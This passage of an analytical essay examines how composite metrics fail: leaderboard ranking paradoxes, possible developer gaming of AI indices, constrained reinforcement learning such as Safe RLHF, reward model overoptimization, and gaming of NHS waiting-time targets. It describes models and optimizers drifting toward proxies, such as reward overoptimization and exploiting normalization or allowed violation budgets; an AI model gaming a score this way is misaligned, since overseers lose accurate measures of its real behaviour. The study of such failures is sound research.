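Without C, A leads by winning three of the five benchmarks. C loses to both models on the first three benchmarks, which gives B half a win on each. On the last two, C finishes between them, so A still beats neither model and B beats both. B's win rate rises to 0.70 and B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed and C comes last. B's developer could cause this on purpose by releasing a weak model with a similar pattern of scores. A leads on mean score with or without C.

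A cleverer way of counting wins would not remove the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections in which each voter ranks at least three candidates and a rule turns these rankings into one overall ranking. Four requirements seem reasonable:

- The rule produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters submit.
- If every voter prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
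- The order of A and B depends only on how voters order those two, and not on where they place C.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four requirements. If we treat benchmarks as voters and AI models as candidates, any leaderboard that uses only the order of models on each benchmark must break at least one of them, and the mean win rate breaks the third.

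The theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, because an average uses the size of the gaps between models' scores as well as their ranking. But an average is only meaningful if a point on one benchmark is comparable to a point on another, so its designer has to justify how much a point on, say, physics problems is worth relative to a point on business documents. The theorem also doesn't imply that reversals are common. If all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order, every sensible rule produces that order.

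In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt examined seven benchmark suites that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each suite they measured diversity, meaning how much the order of models differs between tasks, and sensitivity, meaning how much the overall ranking moves after changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding other models to the comparison or altering a task's scores without altering the order of models on that task. The more diverse suites were more sensitive, whether they averaged scores or combined rankings.

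As with the Human Development Index, the method of combination matters little when the components produce similar rankings. A designer can make a leaderboard stable by filling it with tests that all measure nearly the same thing, but it will then measure little more than any one of those tests, so a stable ranking is not evidence that a suite is broad. When a suite is broad, a lead of a point or two may depend on fairly arbitrary choices about how to combine the scores.

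### Do developers aim at the composite?

Developers care about these indices. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it advertised the model's score on another Artificial Analysis composite, the Coding Agent Index, and its 2.8-point lead over Fable 5. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis has said that NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google also refer to the company when they release models. This shows that developers have a motive to raise their scores, but not that any of them train for it.

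Optimizing for a composite score is easy to confuse with contamination and selective reporting. Contamination means that test questions have ended up in the training data, perhaps by accident. Selective reporting means that a developer publishes only the flattering results. A developer optimizing for a composite would choose training data, or pick between versions of a model, to raise the combined score, and so would put its effort where points are easiest to gain. Of the three, only this is the failure that weighted sums encourage, and there is little public evidence of it.

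The closest documented case is Meta's selection among model variants before it released Llama 4. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Meta was therefore selecting for a single rating rather than for a composite of several tests.

Meta's later models provide a more suggestive example. AA-Omniscience rewards factual accuracy and, separately, a low hallucination rate, which a model can achieve by declining to answer when it is unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1 had fallen by 35 points while its accuracy stayed about the same. At the 4% weight used at the time, that added 1.4 points to the Intelligence Index. In the next release, Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate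 had fallen by another 10 points and accuracy had slipped from 41% to 38%, which could reflect less knowledge or just fewer attempted answers. Accuracy had a weight of 8%, so the model gained 0.4 points for fewer hallucinations and lost 0.24 for lower accuracy, a net gain of 0.16.

A model trained to raise the combined score through the component that is easier to improve would behave this way. But Meta may have wanted a model that admits when it doesn't know, which many users would prefer. The results fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require Meta's training records.

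In version 4.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of evaluations with private questions or answers to 40%, explicitly to prevent gaming. It raised the weight to 45% in version 4.3. Private questions make memorization much harder, but they don't stop a developer from practicing on similar tasks or neglecting abilities that the index leaves out.

### What the composites are good for

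A composite is harder to game than any one of its tests. If a developer inflates the score on a benchmark with a 10% weight by 20 points, the composite rises by only 2 points. To raise it by 10, the developer would have to inflate scores by 20 points on benchmarks that make up half of the total weight. Much of such a broad gain might be real, since it is difficult for a model to get better at business projects, physics and programming without becoming more capable in general. Averaging also cancels part of the random error in each test.

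The indices do seem to track something broad. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 61.4 to 60.2 in early June, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), and it still led by 56 to 55 after the index was revised that month, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Comparisons over long periods also need a composite, because individual benchmarks saturate too quickly. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, so neither test can measure much further progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, proposes using the combined scale to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress.

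An error of two points hardly matters for these purposes, but it matters a great deal for which model ranks first, the result that gets leaderboards the most attention. Fable 5.1, Astra and Opus 5 were within two points of one another in version 4.3, so a 20-point gain on one test with a 10% weight was enough to close the gap, whether it came from a better model, a leaked answer key or answering "I don't know" more often.

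## Constraints, priority orderings and thresholds as alternatives to weighted sums

A weighted sum requires a designer to decide how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. Naming an acceptable level for a component is often easier. A warehouse manager may not know how many extra deliveries justify one broken package, but may know that customers will put up with ten broken packages a day. Constraints, priority orderings and thresholds let designers state their aims this way.

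### One choice under four rules

Suppose a warehouse robot has four speed settings. The weighted sum in the table subtracts the number of damaged packages per day from the number of packages moved per hour.

| Setting | Packages per hour | Damaged per day | Weighted sum | Thresholded sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 59 | 59 |
| B | 80 | 5 | 75 | **75** |
| C | 100 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| D | 130 | 30 | **100** | 50 |

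The weighted sum selects D, the fastest setting.

The constrained form maximizes one component while keeping the others within set minimums or maximums. If the manager asks for the most packages per hour with at most 10 damaged per day, the answer is C.

The lexicographic form ranks the objectives in strict order and uses a lower-ranked objective only to break ties on those above it, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter, then their second. If avoiding damage ranks first, this method selects A, and speed does not matter because no other setting ties with A on damage.

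The thresholded form gives credit for a component only up to a set level. If the manager needs 80 packages per hour and has no use for more, the score becomes min(packages, 80) − damaged, and the answer is B.

### How a multiplier replaces the weight

A training algorithm still needs one number to maximize. Most constrained methods therefore turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

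L = R − λ·(C − d)

Here R is the average reward, C is the average cost and d is the limit on the cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the system to raise R − λC, treating λ as fixed.
2. Measure the average cost C of the new behavior.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η·(C − d)), where η is a small step size.

The multiplier rises while the system exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. With a limit of 10, a step size of 0.05 and a starting value of zero, the robot's training would go like this:

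| Round | λ | Best setting | Damaged per day | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | D | 30 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | D | 30 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | C | 10 | 0 |

The multiplier stays at 2, an exchange rate of two packages per hour for each damaged package per day. The manager did not have to choose this rate but can check afterwards whether it is reasonable.

### When a weighted sum gives the same answer

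Any fixed weight on damage between 1.5 and 4 would also have selected C. Sometimes, though, a constraint can select an option that no weighted sum can. Of the five electric bicycles compared earlier, no weighted sum selected the balanced design, which scored 4 points for range and 4 for lightness. A company would get that design by choosing the lightest bicycle with a range score of at least 4.

The Lagrangian method would not find it, however, because the method maximizes a weighted sum at every step. It would switch between the two extreme designs as λ moved above and below 1.

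If only averages matter, as they did for the bicycle rental company, mixing options fills in any dent in the Pareto front. Every constrained optimum then also maximizes some weighted sum, provided that at least one policy satisfies all the limits with room to spare. Usually only averages matter in reinforcement learning, since its rewards are averages and its policies can be random. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the existence of a policy with room to spare as a standard requirement for the Lagrangian method to work.

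But other policies may maximize the same sum. If the robot's limit is 20 damaged packages a day, the best plan is to spend half the days on C and half on D, which averages 115 packages per hour. Only a weight of 1.5 makes this plan optimal, and C and D then tie. A robot trained with that weight might use D every day and damage 30 packages a day.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this problem occurs with every fixed weighting. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in a corridor between them. From a room it can stay or enter the corridor, and from the corridor it must enter one of the rooms. Choosing at random each time solves the task. If the reward is a weighted sum of time in the three places, equal weights make every policy equally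 good, including one that never leaves the first room. All other weights favor policies that break a requirement.

They solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training, while the robot works. When the robot has neglected a room, that room's multiplier rises until the robot goes there. They prove that the robot then meets its requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible result. *ReLOAD* (2023) instead changes the training updates so that the final policy converges, not just the average of the policies produced during training.

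### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately on each and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

Rankings show only that one answer is more harmful than another, so they give no natural place to set a limit. Adding labels that marked each answer as safe or harmful to the training pushed the harm scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The language model then learned to maximize average helpfulness while keeping its average harm score below a limit.

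The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. In their own tests, the share of answers that crowdworkers considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. Not all of this improvement came from the multiplier, because each round added new labels and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

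A comparison with fixed weights is more informative. In the first round, Dai and colleagues also trained models on helpfulness minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Multiples of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still preferred those from Safe RLHF. They tested no multiples between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

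Separate questions also made the crowdworkers' task easier. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference.

The main weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost. If half of a model's answers have a cost of −3 and the other half are harmful, with a cost of +1, the average is −1, well within the limit. Very safe answers to some users thus offset harmful answers to others, which the constraint should have prevented. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every answer but considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

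Later methods address this weakness. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes another drawback of Safe RLHF, which is the amount of training it requires, since developers have to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself.

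### The point where more reward lowers quality

Limits can also stop a system from pursuing a component metric after it stops being a good guide. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording of the model's reply matched a human reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

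When the researchers trained on either reward alone, the quality of the text rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which quality peaks the "proxy point". Because the two rewards are correlated, the best values for the pair differ from the peaks found separately. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the results from all the runs and set the targets at its highest point, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

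They then trained the model to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while hitting both targets exactly. With an exact target, the multiplier can become negative, so the model loses reward for overshooting. This worked better than the best fixed weights from ten trial runs and held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% lower sped up early progress but reduced final quality, and setting them 10% higher also reduced quality.

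Treating the targets as ceilings worked less well. The training reward still pushed both components up while the constraints pushed them down, and the multipliers swung back and forth.

The experiment measured quality as the average of six automatic metrics of wording and variety. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these metrics so that too much optimization would lower the score, not to represent human judgment. The study therefore shows that constraints can use a known proxy point, but not how often real reward models have one. Finding the point also requires evaluating the true measure of quality repeatedly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a reward model based on a language model and chooses the most conservative proxy point from several runs.

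*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) takes a less abrupt approach, reshaping each reward so that gains above an acceptable level count for little and very low values count heavily.

### Constraints in GRPO

GRPO's normalization can distort a multiplier just as it distorts a fixed weight. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that if developers add the reward and the penalties before normalizing, the effective multiplier on constraint k is

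λ_k · σ_k / σ_total

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that constraint's violations within the group and σ_total is that of the combined score. A change in one multiplier therefore also changes the influence of the reward and all the other constraints. They avoid this by normalizing each component first and applying the multipliers afterwards. They also limit how often a violation occurs, rather than its average severity, so a very safe result cannot offset a violation.

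The method was tested on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans routes for a simulated car. The limits allowed at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, and driving in the wrong direction in at most 1% of cases each. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on real road scenes.

| Training | Avoiding collisions | Staying in drivable area | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
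| Equal weights, normalized separately | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Overall score as the reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Constraints, combined before normalizing | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constraints, normalized separately | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With equal weights, the car made more progress but left the road more often. Training directly on the overall score gave a lower overall score than training with constraints. That score is zero whenever the car breaks a rule, so the model learns little from plans that break one rule but are otherwise good. With constraints, it can learn from partial improvements.

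Even the best version scored well below 0.99 for collisions and the drivable area. A trained system may not meet the limits set in training, so developers still have to check. An older constrained method, PPO-Lagrangian, scored slightly higher overall on a second set of harder, synthetic scenes, at 0.536 compared with 0.516.

Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school math problems, with brevity as the reward and a minimum rate of correct answers as one of the constraints. The failed Lagrangian variant described earlier did the reverse and set a minimum for brevity. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of the problems correctly, using 257 tokens on average. When trained with GDPO, which has no such minimum, it used 127 tokens but answered only 76.8% correctly.

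### Strict priorities

Unlike a constraint, a priority ordering doesn't require the designer to know roughly what is achievable, because it starts from the best available result. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, defines it as a series of steps that narrow the set of policies. The first step keeps every policy whose score on the first objective is within ε₁ of the best possible. From those, the second keeps every policy within ε₂ of the best on the second objective, and so on.

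The slack ε₁ determines how much the second objective can affect the choice. With no slack, the warehouse robot uses setting A. A slack of 4 damaged packages a day allows A and B, and the robot uses B because it is faster. A slack of 9 also allows C, and the robot uses C because it is the fastest of the three.

Without slack, lower priorities can have almost no influence. If an engineer found a setting that moved 200 packages an hour and damaged two a day, the strict rule would still choose A, which damages one. The second objective matters only when settings tie on the first, and exact ties are rare when a measurement has several decimal places.

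It is also hard to train agents to follow priority orderings. Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a decision from the values of the situations it leads to. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) explains that this equation does not apply to lexicographic (priority-ordered) objectives. Earlier methods were therefore heuristics without guarantees, and agents trained with them could fail to reach their goal. The paper proposes improvements and a different training algorithm.

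### Is one reward enough?

These difficulties bear on a wider dispute about whether a single number can express everything an agent should do. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing a scalar reward, a single number at each step, is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. They argued that such a reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases.

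In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that agents should keep several objectives separate, and that relying on a single reward in very capable systems risks unsafe behavior.

The example of the robot with two rooms supports part of each position. No fixed weighted sum of time in each place makes the robot do its job reliably. But Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train it on an ordinary scalar reward after adding the current multipliers to its input. A single reward that can depend on what has happened so far can therefore express more than a fixed weighted sum.

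Strict priorities are harder to express with weights. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no single number can represent a lexicographic preference over two continuously varying quantities. With four settings, a weight above 5 on damage makes the robot choose A, but with a continuous range of speeds no finite weight is always large enough. This is a limited objection in practice, since few people would give up any amount of speed to avoid the slightest risk of damage.

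Keeping the objectives separate lets developers change the trade-off later, which is useful even where one number would do. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

### Impossible limits and noisy measurements

If no behavior satisfies a limit, the multiplier never stops rising. If the warehouse manager allows no damaged packages at all, for example, the robot will settle on A, but A damages one package a day, so λ increases by 0.05 in every round. The penalty eventually far outweighs the reward, and speed has almost no influence on training. When Moskovitz and colleagues searched for good targets, they stopped each attempt after an eighth of the total training time, because most of a run could otherwise be spent training the model toward a combination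 it could not reach.

Measurement error matters most near the limit. Suppose a setting damages 11 packages a day on average, and the manager tests it for ten days against a limit of 10 a day. If the damage occurs at random, the setting has about an 18% chance of passing. If the manager tests ten such settings, there is about an 86% chance that at least one passes. An optimizer that selects the fastest setting under the limit will favor those that passed by luck. A stricter limit during testing reduces this risk but gives up some speed.

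An optimizer also has no reason to do better than the limit when that would reduce its reward. In another experiment by Girgis and colleagues, an agent crossing a grid was allowed to step on lava or run low on battery at most 1% of the time. With their preferred method, the violation rates rose towards 1% during training. The researchers count this as a success because the agent was using the risk it was allowed, but a designer who chose 1% as the worst tolerable rate and hoped for a lower one would be disappointed.

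### England's waiting-time targets

People respond to limits in a similar way. From 2001, the British government gave each organization in England's National Health Service a star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which were "key targets". Managers of organizations that did badly faced public criticism and a higher risk of dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared the reported results with evidence of gaming.

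The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but after the standard became a key target, even the worst reached nearly 70%. In March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list for planned hospital treatment in England had waited more than a year. The other UK countries did not use star ratings, and the share there was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

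Some of the reported improvement was not real. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Their records showed a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few responses just after it. Official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients in 2004–05 left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but an error that large would be surprising.

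Thresholds reward only the improvements that cross them. Under an eight-minute target, an ambulance service got credit for reaching a patient in 7 minutes 55 seconds instead of 8 minutes 10 seconds, but not for cutting a response from 15 minutes to 9. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. The American hospital safety rule has a similar effect.

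Other patients lost care that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new emergencies.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, because the government had not audited the figures systematically. Bevan later took a more favorable view in an opinion article, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), in which he answered no and argued that targets had led to real improvements in care.

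Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found stronger evidence for this in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018). They used the bunching of emergency patients around the four-hour mark to estimate how long those patients would have waited without the target. The target shortened their waits by an estimated 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. It also led doctors to order more treatment and admit more patients to hospital, but the economists attribute the lives saved mainly to the shorter waits. Some of the patients who left just before four hours therefore did receive care sooner, so a cluster of departures at that point does not prove manipulation.

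## Whether aggregation failures fit the four Goodhart types

Ambulance services that falsified their response times are a clear case of adversarial Goodhart, because they broke the link between the target and good care for reasons of their own. It is harder to classify the electric bicycles, where no weighted sum of two accurate measurements could select the balanced design. The argument for giving such failures a type of their own goes like this:

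1. The four types describe what can go wrong between one proxy and one goal.
2. A composite can fail even if every component is exact and has a real effect on the goal, and nobody is cheating.
3. Such a failure is therefore not regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial.

### Why the argument fails as it stands

Manheim and Garrabrant define their four types for one proxy and one goal, both of which are functions that assign a number to every state of a system. They claim in a footnote that using multiple metrics "follows similar dynamics", but they give no argument for this.

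However, a composite assigns one number to every state, just as a single metric does. It may draw on eight measurements, but once the designer has chosen a formula, the optimizer has a single proxy to raise. Even when every component is exact, the total can differ from the goal, and the four types classify that gap.

The opposite claim, that every aggregation failure must fit one of the four types, has no better support. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), proposed "(at least) four" mechanisms. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional and extremal types are statistical while the adversarial type refers to agents, which makes it hard to show that the list is complete or that its entries don't overlap. They probably do overlap, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats causal Goodhart as a generalization of the regressional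 type. Its example is a reward model that learns to reward long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

Garrabrant also wrote that regressional Goodhart appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same. By that standard, every imperfect composite fits at least one type, but the label is not very informative. A more useful test is whether a type's diagnosis and usual remedy would help the designer.

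### A workshop that counts parts

Suppose a workshop has 200 hours to make lamp bases, which take two hours each, and lampshades, which take one. Let x be the number of bases and y the number of shades, both in hundreds, so that

2x + y ≤ 2, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The owner wants complete lamps, so the goal is G = min(x, y). The workshop's score is the number of parts, M = x + y. A shade takes half as long to make as a base and counts the same, so the highest score comes from (0, 2), which is 200 shades and no lamps. The owner does best with (2/3, 2/3), which makes about 67 lamps from 133 parts. The counts are exact, every lamp needs both parts, and nobody cheated.

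This case fits regressional Goodhart only partly. The score x + y equals min(x, y) + max(x, y), which is the number of lamps plus the larger of the two piles. The larger pile is therefore the "error", and maximizing the score does select for it. But this error isn't noise, because anyone who knows x and y can calculate it. For a purely regressional problem, Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value anyway, since it is still the best bet, but here that option is the plan with no lamps.

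The causal type fits in one respect, because once there are more shades than bases, another shade raises the score without adding a lamp. But Garrabrant's test for this type is whether the problem goes away when you choose among existing options instead of intervening. Here it doesn't, because an owner who picked the plan with the most parts from a list of all feasible plans would still get 200 shades.

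The failure isn't adversarial either, because nobody in the example has a conflicting goal. If the owner paid the staff for each part they made, the staff's choice would match what Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect, in which an agent responding to an incentive causes an extremal failure or worsens a regressional one. But an owner working alone and following the same score would make the same 200 shades.

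The extremal type fits best. The table shows the average number of lamps at each score if every feasible plan is equally likely.

| Parts | Average number of complete lamps |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 124 | 35 |
| 150 | 25 |
| 180 | 10 |
| 200 | 0 |

The number of lamps rises with the number of parts up to a point, then falls. Garrabrant illustrates extremal Goodhart with a similar case, in which two quantities are correlated but a boundary limits which combinations are possible. With enough options, the boundary rather than the correlation determines the result. A comment on *Constructing Goodhart* describes a related case in which the goal is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the options lie inside a circle. Raising x helps over most of the circle, until the chosen option reaches the Pareto front.

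Still, extremal Goodhart is supposed to begin where an observed relationship breaks down, and the formula for lamps is the same at every scale. A plan with 10 bases and 30 shades has more parts than one with 15 of each but makes fewer lamps, even though neither comes close to using all the hours. The usual remedy, settling for a high but not extreme score, recovers only part of the loss. The best score to stop at is 124 parts, where an average plan makes 35 lamps, about half as many as optimizing the right formula would produce.

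Stopping early can work better when an optimizer improves a plan step by step. Starting from 50 bases and 50 shades, an optimizer that follows the steepest slope of x + y adds both parts in equal numbers, raising the output from 50 lamps to 67 when the hours run out. It then starts trading bases for shades, so stopping just before it does gives the best possible plan. This depends on a balanced start, because from 10 bases and 50 shades the same procedure reaches only 53 lamps when the hours run out.

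### Right components, wrong formula

Model insufficiency, a subtype of extremal Goodhart described by Manheim and Garrabrant, comes closer to the workshop's mistake. It covers metrics that only approximate the true relationship, including cases where the designer preferred a simpler measure. Counting parts is simpler than counting lamps. But Manheim and Garrabrant assume that the approximation is fairly accurate where the designer first observed it, and the parts score ranks some plans wrongly at every level of output.

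Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of proxy. Some leave out features that matter, some measure different features that correlate with the goal, and some have the right features but a simpler functional form than the goal, such as x + y in place of αx + βy when nobody knows the weights. An aggregate that fails even though its component metrics are sound is a proxy of this last kind.

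Neth's formal results are mainly about missing features. He shows that optimization eventually makes things worse than they are now if some missing feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. He prefers this condition to the one in "Consequences of Misaligned AI", which excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get.

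Similar reasoning applies to the parts score, even though it includes every component. Maximizing the score reduces the number of bases to zero, and if the workshop makes 50 lamps today, every plan without bases is worse than the current one. A wrong formula can therefore do the same damage as a missing component, but it is easier to fix because the workshop already counts everything it needs.

A rival classification, Mateusz's *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, divides Goodhart problems by what the designer got wrong: which variables affect which, how they affect them, or how much is random. A wrong formula is an error of the second kind, a functional error, and Mateusz treats extremal Goodhart as a special case of functional error. "Functional" describes the workshop's mistake better than "extremal" does, because it directs the owner to the formula instead of the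 size of the score.

The typology is meant to be complete, but it attributes every Goodhart problem to ignorance or limited computation. This seems to leave out cases where a designer knows the right formula but can't get a committee to adopt it.

### Wrong exchange rates

Suppose the workshop sells bases and shades separately, and a base is worth three times as much as a shade. The goal is now 3x + y, so the score x + y has the right form but the wrong weights.

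If x and y varied independently and by the same amount, the score and the goal would have a correlation of 0.89. This looks like a mild regressional problem. But when the workshop uses all its hours, y = 2 − 2x, so

M = 2 − x and G = 2 + x

The correlation along this front is −1. The plan with the highest score, 200 shades, is the least valuable plan that uses all the hours. Making 100 bases instead would be worth as much as 300 shades.

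It is reasonable to call this failure extremal, because the relationship between score and value reverses at the boundary, but that diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy. The owner would respond by limiting how hard the staff pursued the score. Recognizing that the exchange rate was wrong would instead lead the owner to ask what a base is worth, and to end up with 100 bases.

Wrong weights can also be harmless. If a base were worth only 1.9 shades, 200 shades would be the best plan, and equal weights would still select it.

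### Scores that depend on the competition

In the earlier university example, a newcomer reversed the order of P and Q, although neither had changed. This reversal can fit the four types if the "state" includes every university in the ranking, since the score is then a function of the state. A newcomer that arrives by chance adds noise, which makes the failure regressional. The failure is adversarial when a developer releases a weak AI model to raise another model's rank on a leaderboard.

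However, Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the relationship between a proxy and its goal. Adding a university to a ranking can reverse the order of two others even when nobody is optimizing. The reversal is therefore a defect in the score rather than a Goodhart failure, though an optimizer may later exploit it.

Calling the failure noise also suggests the usual remedy of more or better measurements, which would not help here because every measurement is already exact. Fixing the bounds of the scale in advance prevents the reversal under min-max scaling. If a leaderboard uses only the order of models on each benchmark, Arrow's theorem limits what any change of formula can achieve.

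### Normalization inside the optimizer

When a model gets every answer to a prompt wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can give a brevity reward its full effect even if its weight is 0.001. The developer's stated formula may be a good proxy for the goal, but training doesn't follow it.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on a reward that gave correctness a weight of 0.9 and negative answers a weight of 0.1. The model ended up giving almost only negative answers and was right 2% to 3% of the time, which earns about 0.12 by the stated formula. The same model trained on correctness alone was right 31% of the time, which would have earned about 0.28. The optimizer therefore did badly on both the proxy and the goal, whereas in a Goodhart failure an optimizer does well on the proxy and badly only on the goal.

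Redefining the proxy as whatever the algorithm in effect maximizes would make the four types usable, but it would hide the source of the error. A developer would find nothing wrong with the stated weights and would need to change the algorithm or use a gate instead. The algorithm may also not maximize any fixed function, since the influence of the brevity reward varies between prompts and changes as the model learns.

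### Goals with no agreed ordering

Manheim lists four causes of failure in metrics: unsuitable data, imperfect correlation, incentives based on misused correlations, and goals that are unknown, incoherent or in conflict. He notes that the first three assume, as Goodhart did, that people understand the goal and that it makes sense. This assumption often fails in education. People want schools to prepare pupils for jobs, encourage curiosity and produce informed citizens, but those in charge seldom discuss which matters most.

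Suppose the workshop has two owners, one who profits only from bases and one who profits only from shades. Maximizing the number of parts gives the second owner as much as possible and the first owner nothing. We could apply the four types by treating each owner's profit as a separate goal. Maximizing the score then leads to the best plan for one goal and the worst for the other.

This only restates the dispute. The plan is on the Pareto front, so no alternative is better for both owners, and they share no goal G by which to call it a mistake. Measuring more precisely or optimizing less would not settle what the workshop should make. Manheim recommends structured discussion and compromise, and warns that an incoherent metric for incompatible goals is often worse than no metric.

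Of these failures, a conflict over goals is the strongest candidate for falling outside the four Goodhart types, because each type requires a goal. Mateusz likewise says that optimization presupposes a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, and Neth sets the problem aside by assuming that a correct way to make trade-offs exists. But the conflict between the owners exists before anyone builds a composite, and combining the metrics into a single number hides it.

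### Is moving effort to the cheapest component adversarial?

Another objection is that people who neglect one component for an easier one, as the software team did when it wrote documentation instead of fixing security flaws, are gaming the score. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial type includes this, since it covers any agent whose different goals cause the collapse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a narrower definition, in which the system being trained actively manipulates the proxy. The software team doesn't fit that definition, because its pages are real and the manager counts them correctly.

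Wang and Huang make a similar distinction. In what they call the Goodhart regime, an agent moves effort towards the qualities that a fixed evaluation covers. In the Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent spends some effort making its output harder to evaluate. Covering more qualities improves results in the Goodhart regime. They present their claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures.

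The remedies differ too. Garrabrant suggests keeping a proxy secret from adversaries who are not too intelligent. Secrecy might stop the software team from working out that pages are the easiest way to score, but it wouldn't help a manager who used the same weights to plan the team's time. That manager would also choose ten pages and no security fixes, even though no adversary is involved. In a reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim argued that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, calling a failure adversarial doesn't explain how the composite went wrong.

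The causal type fits no better, because the failure doesn't require an intervention. A manager who only chose the highest-scoring of several existing teams could also end up with the team that wrote ten pages.

### A separate origin or a separate type

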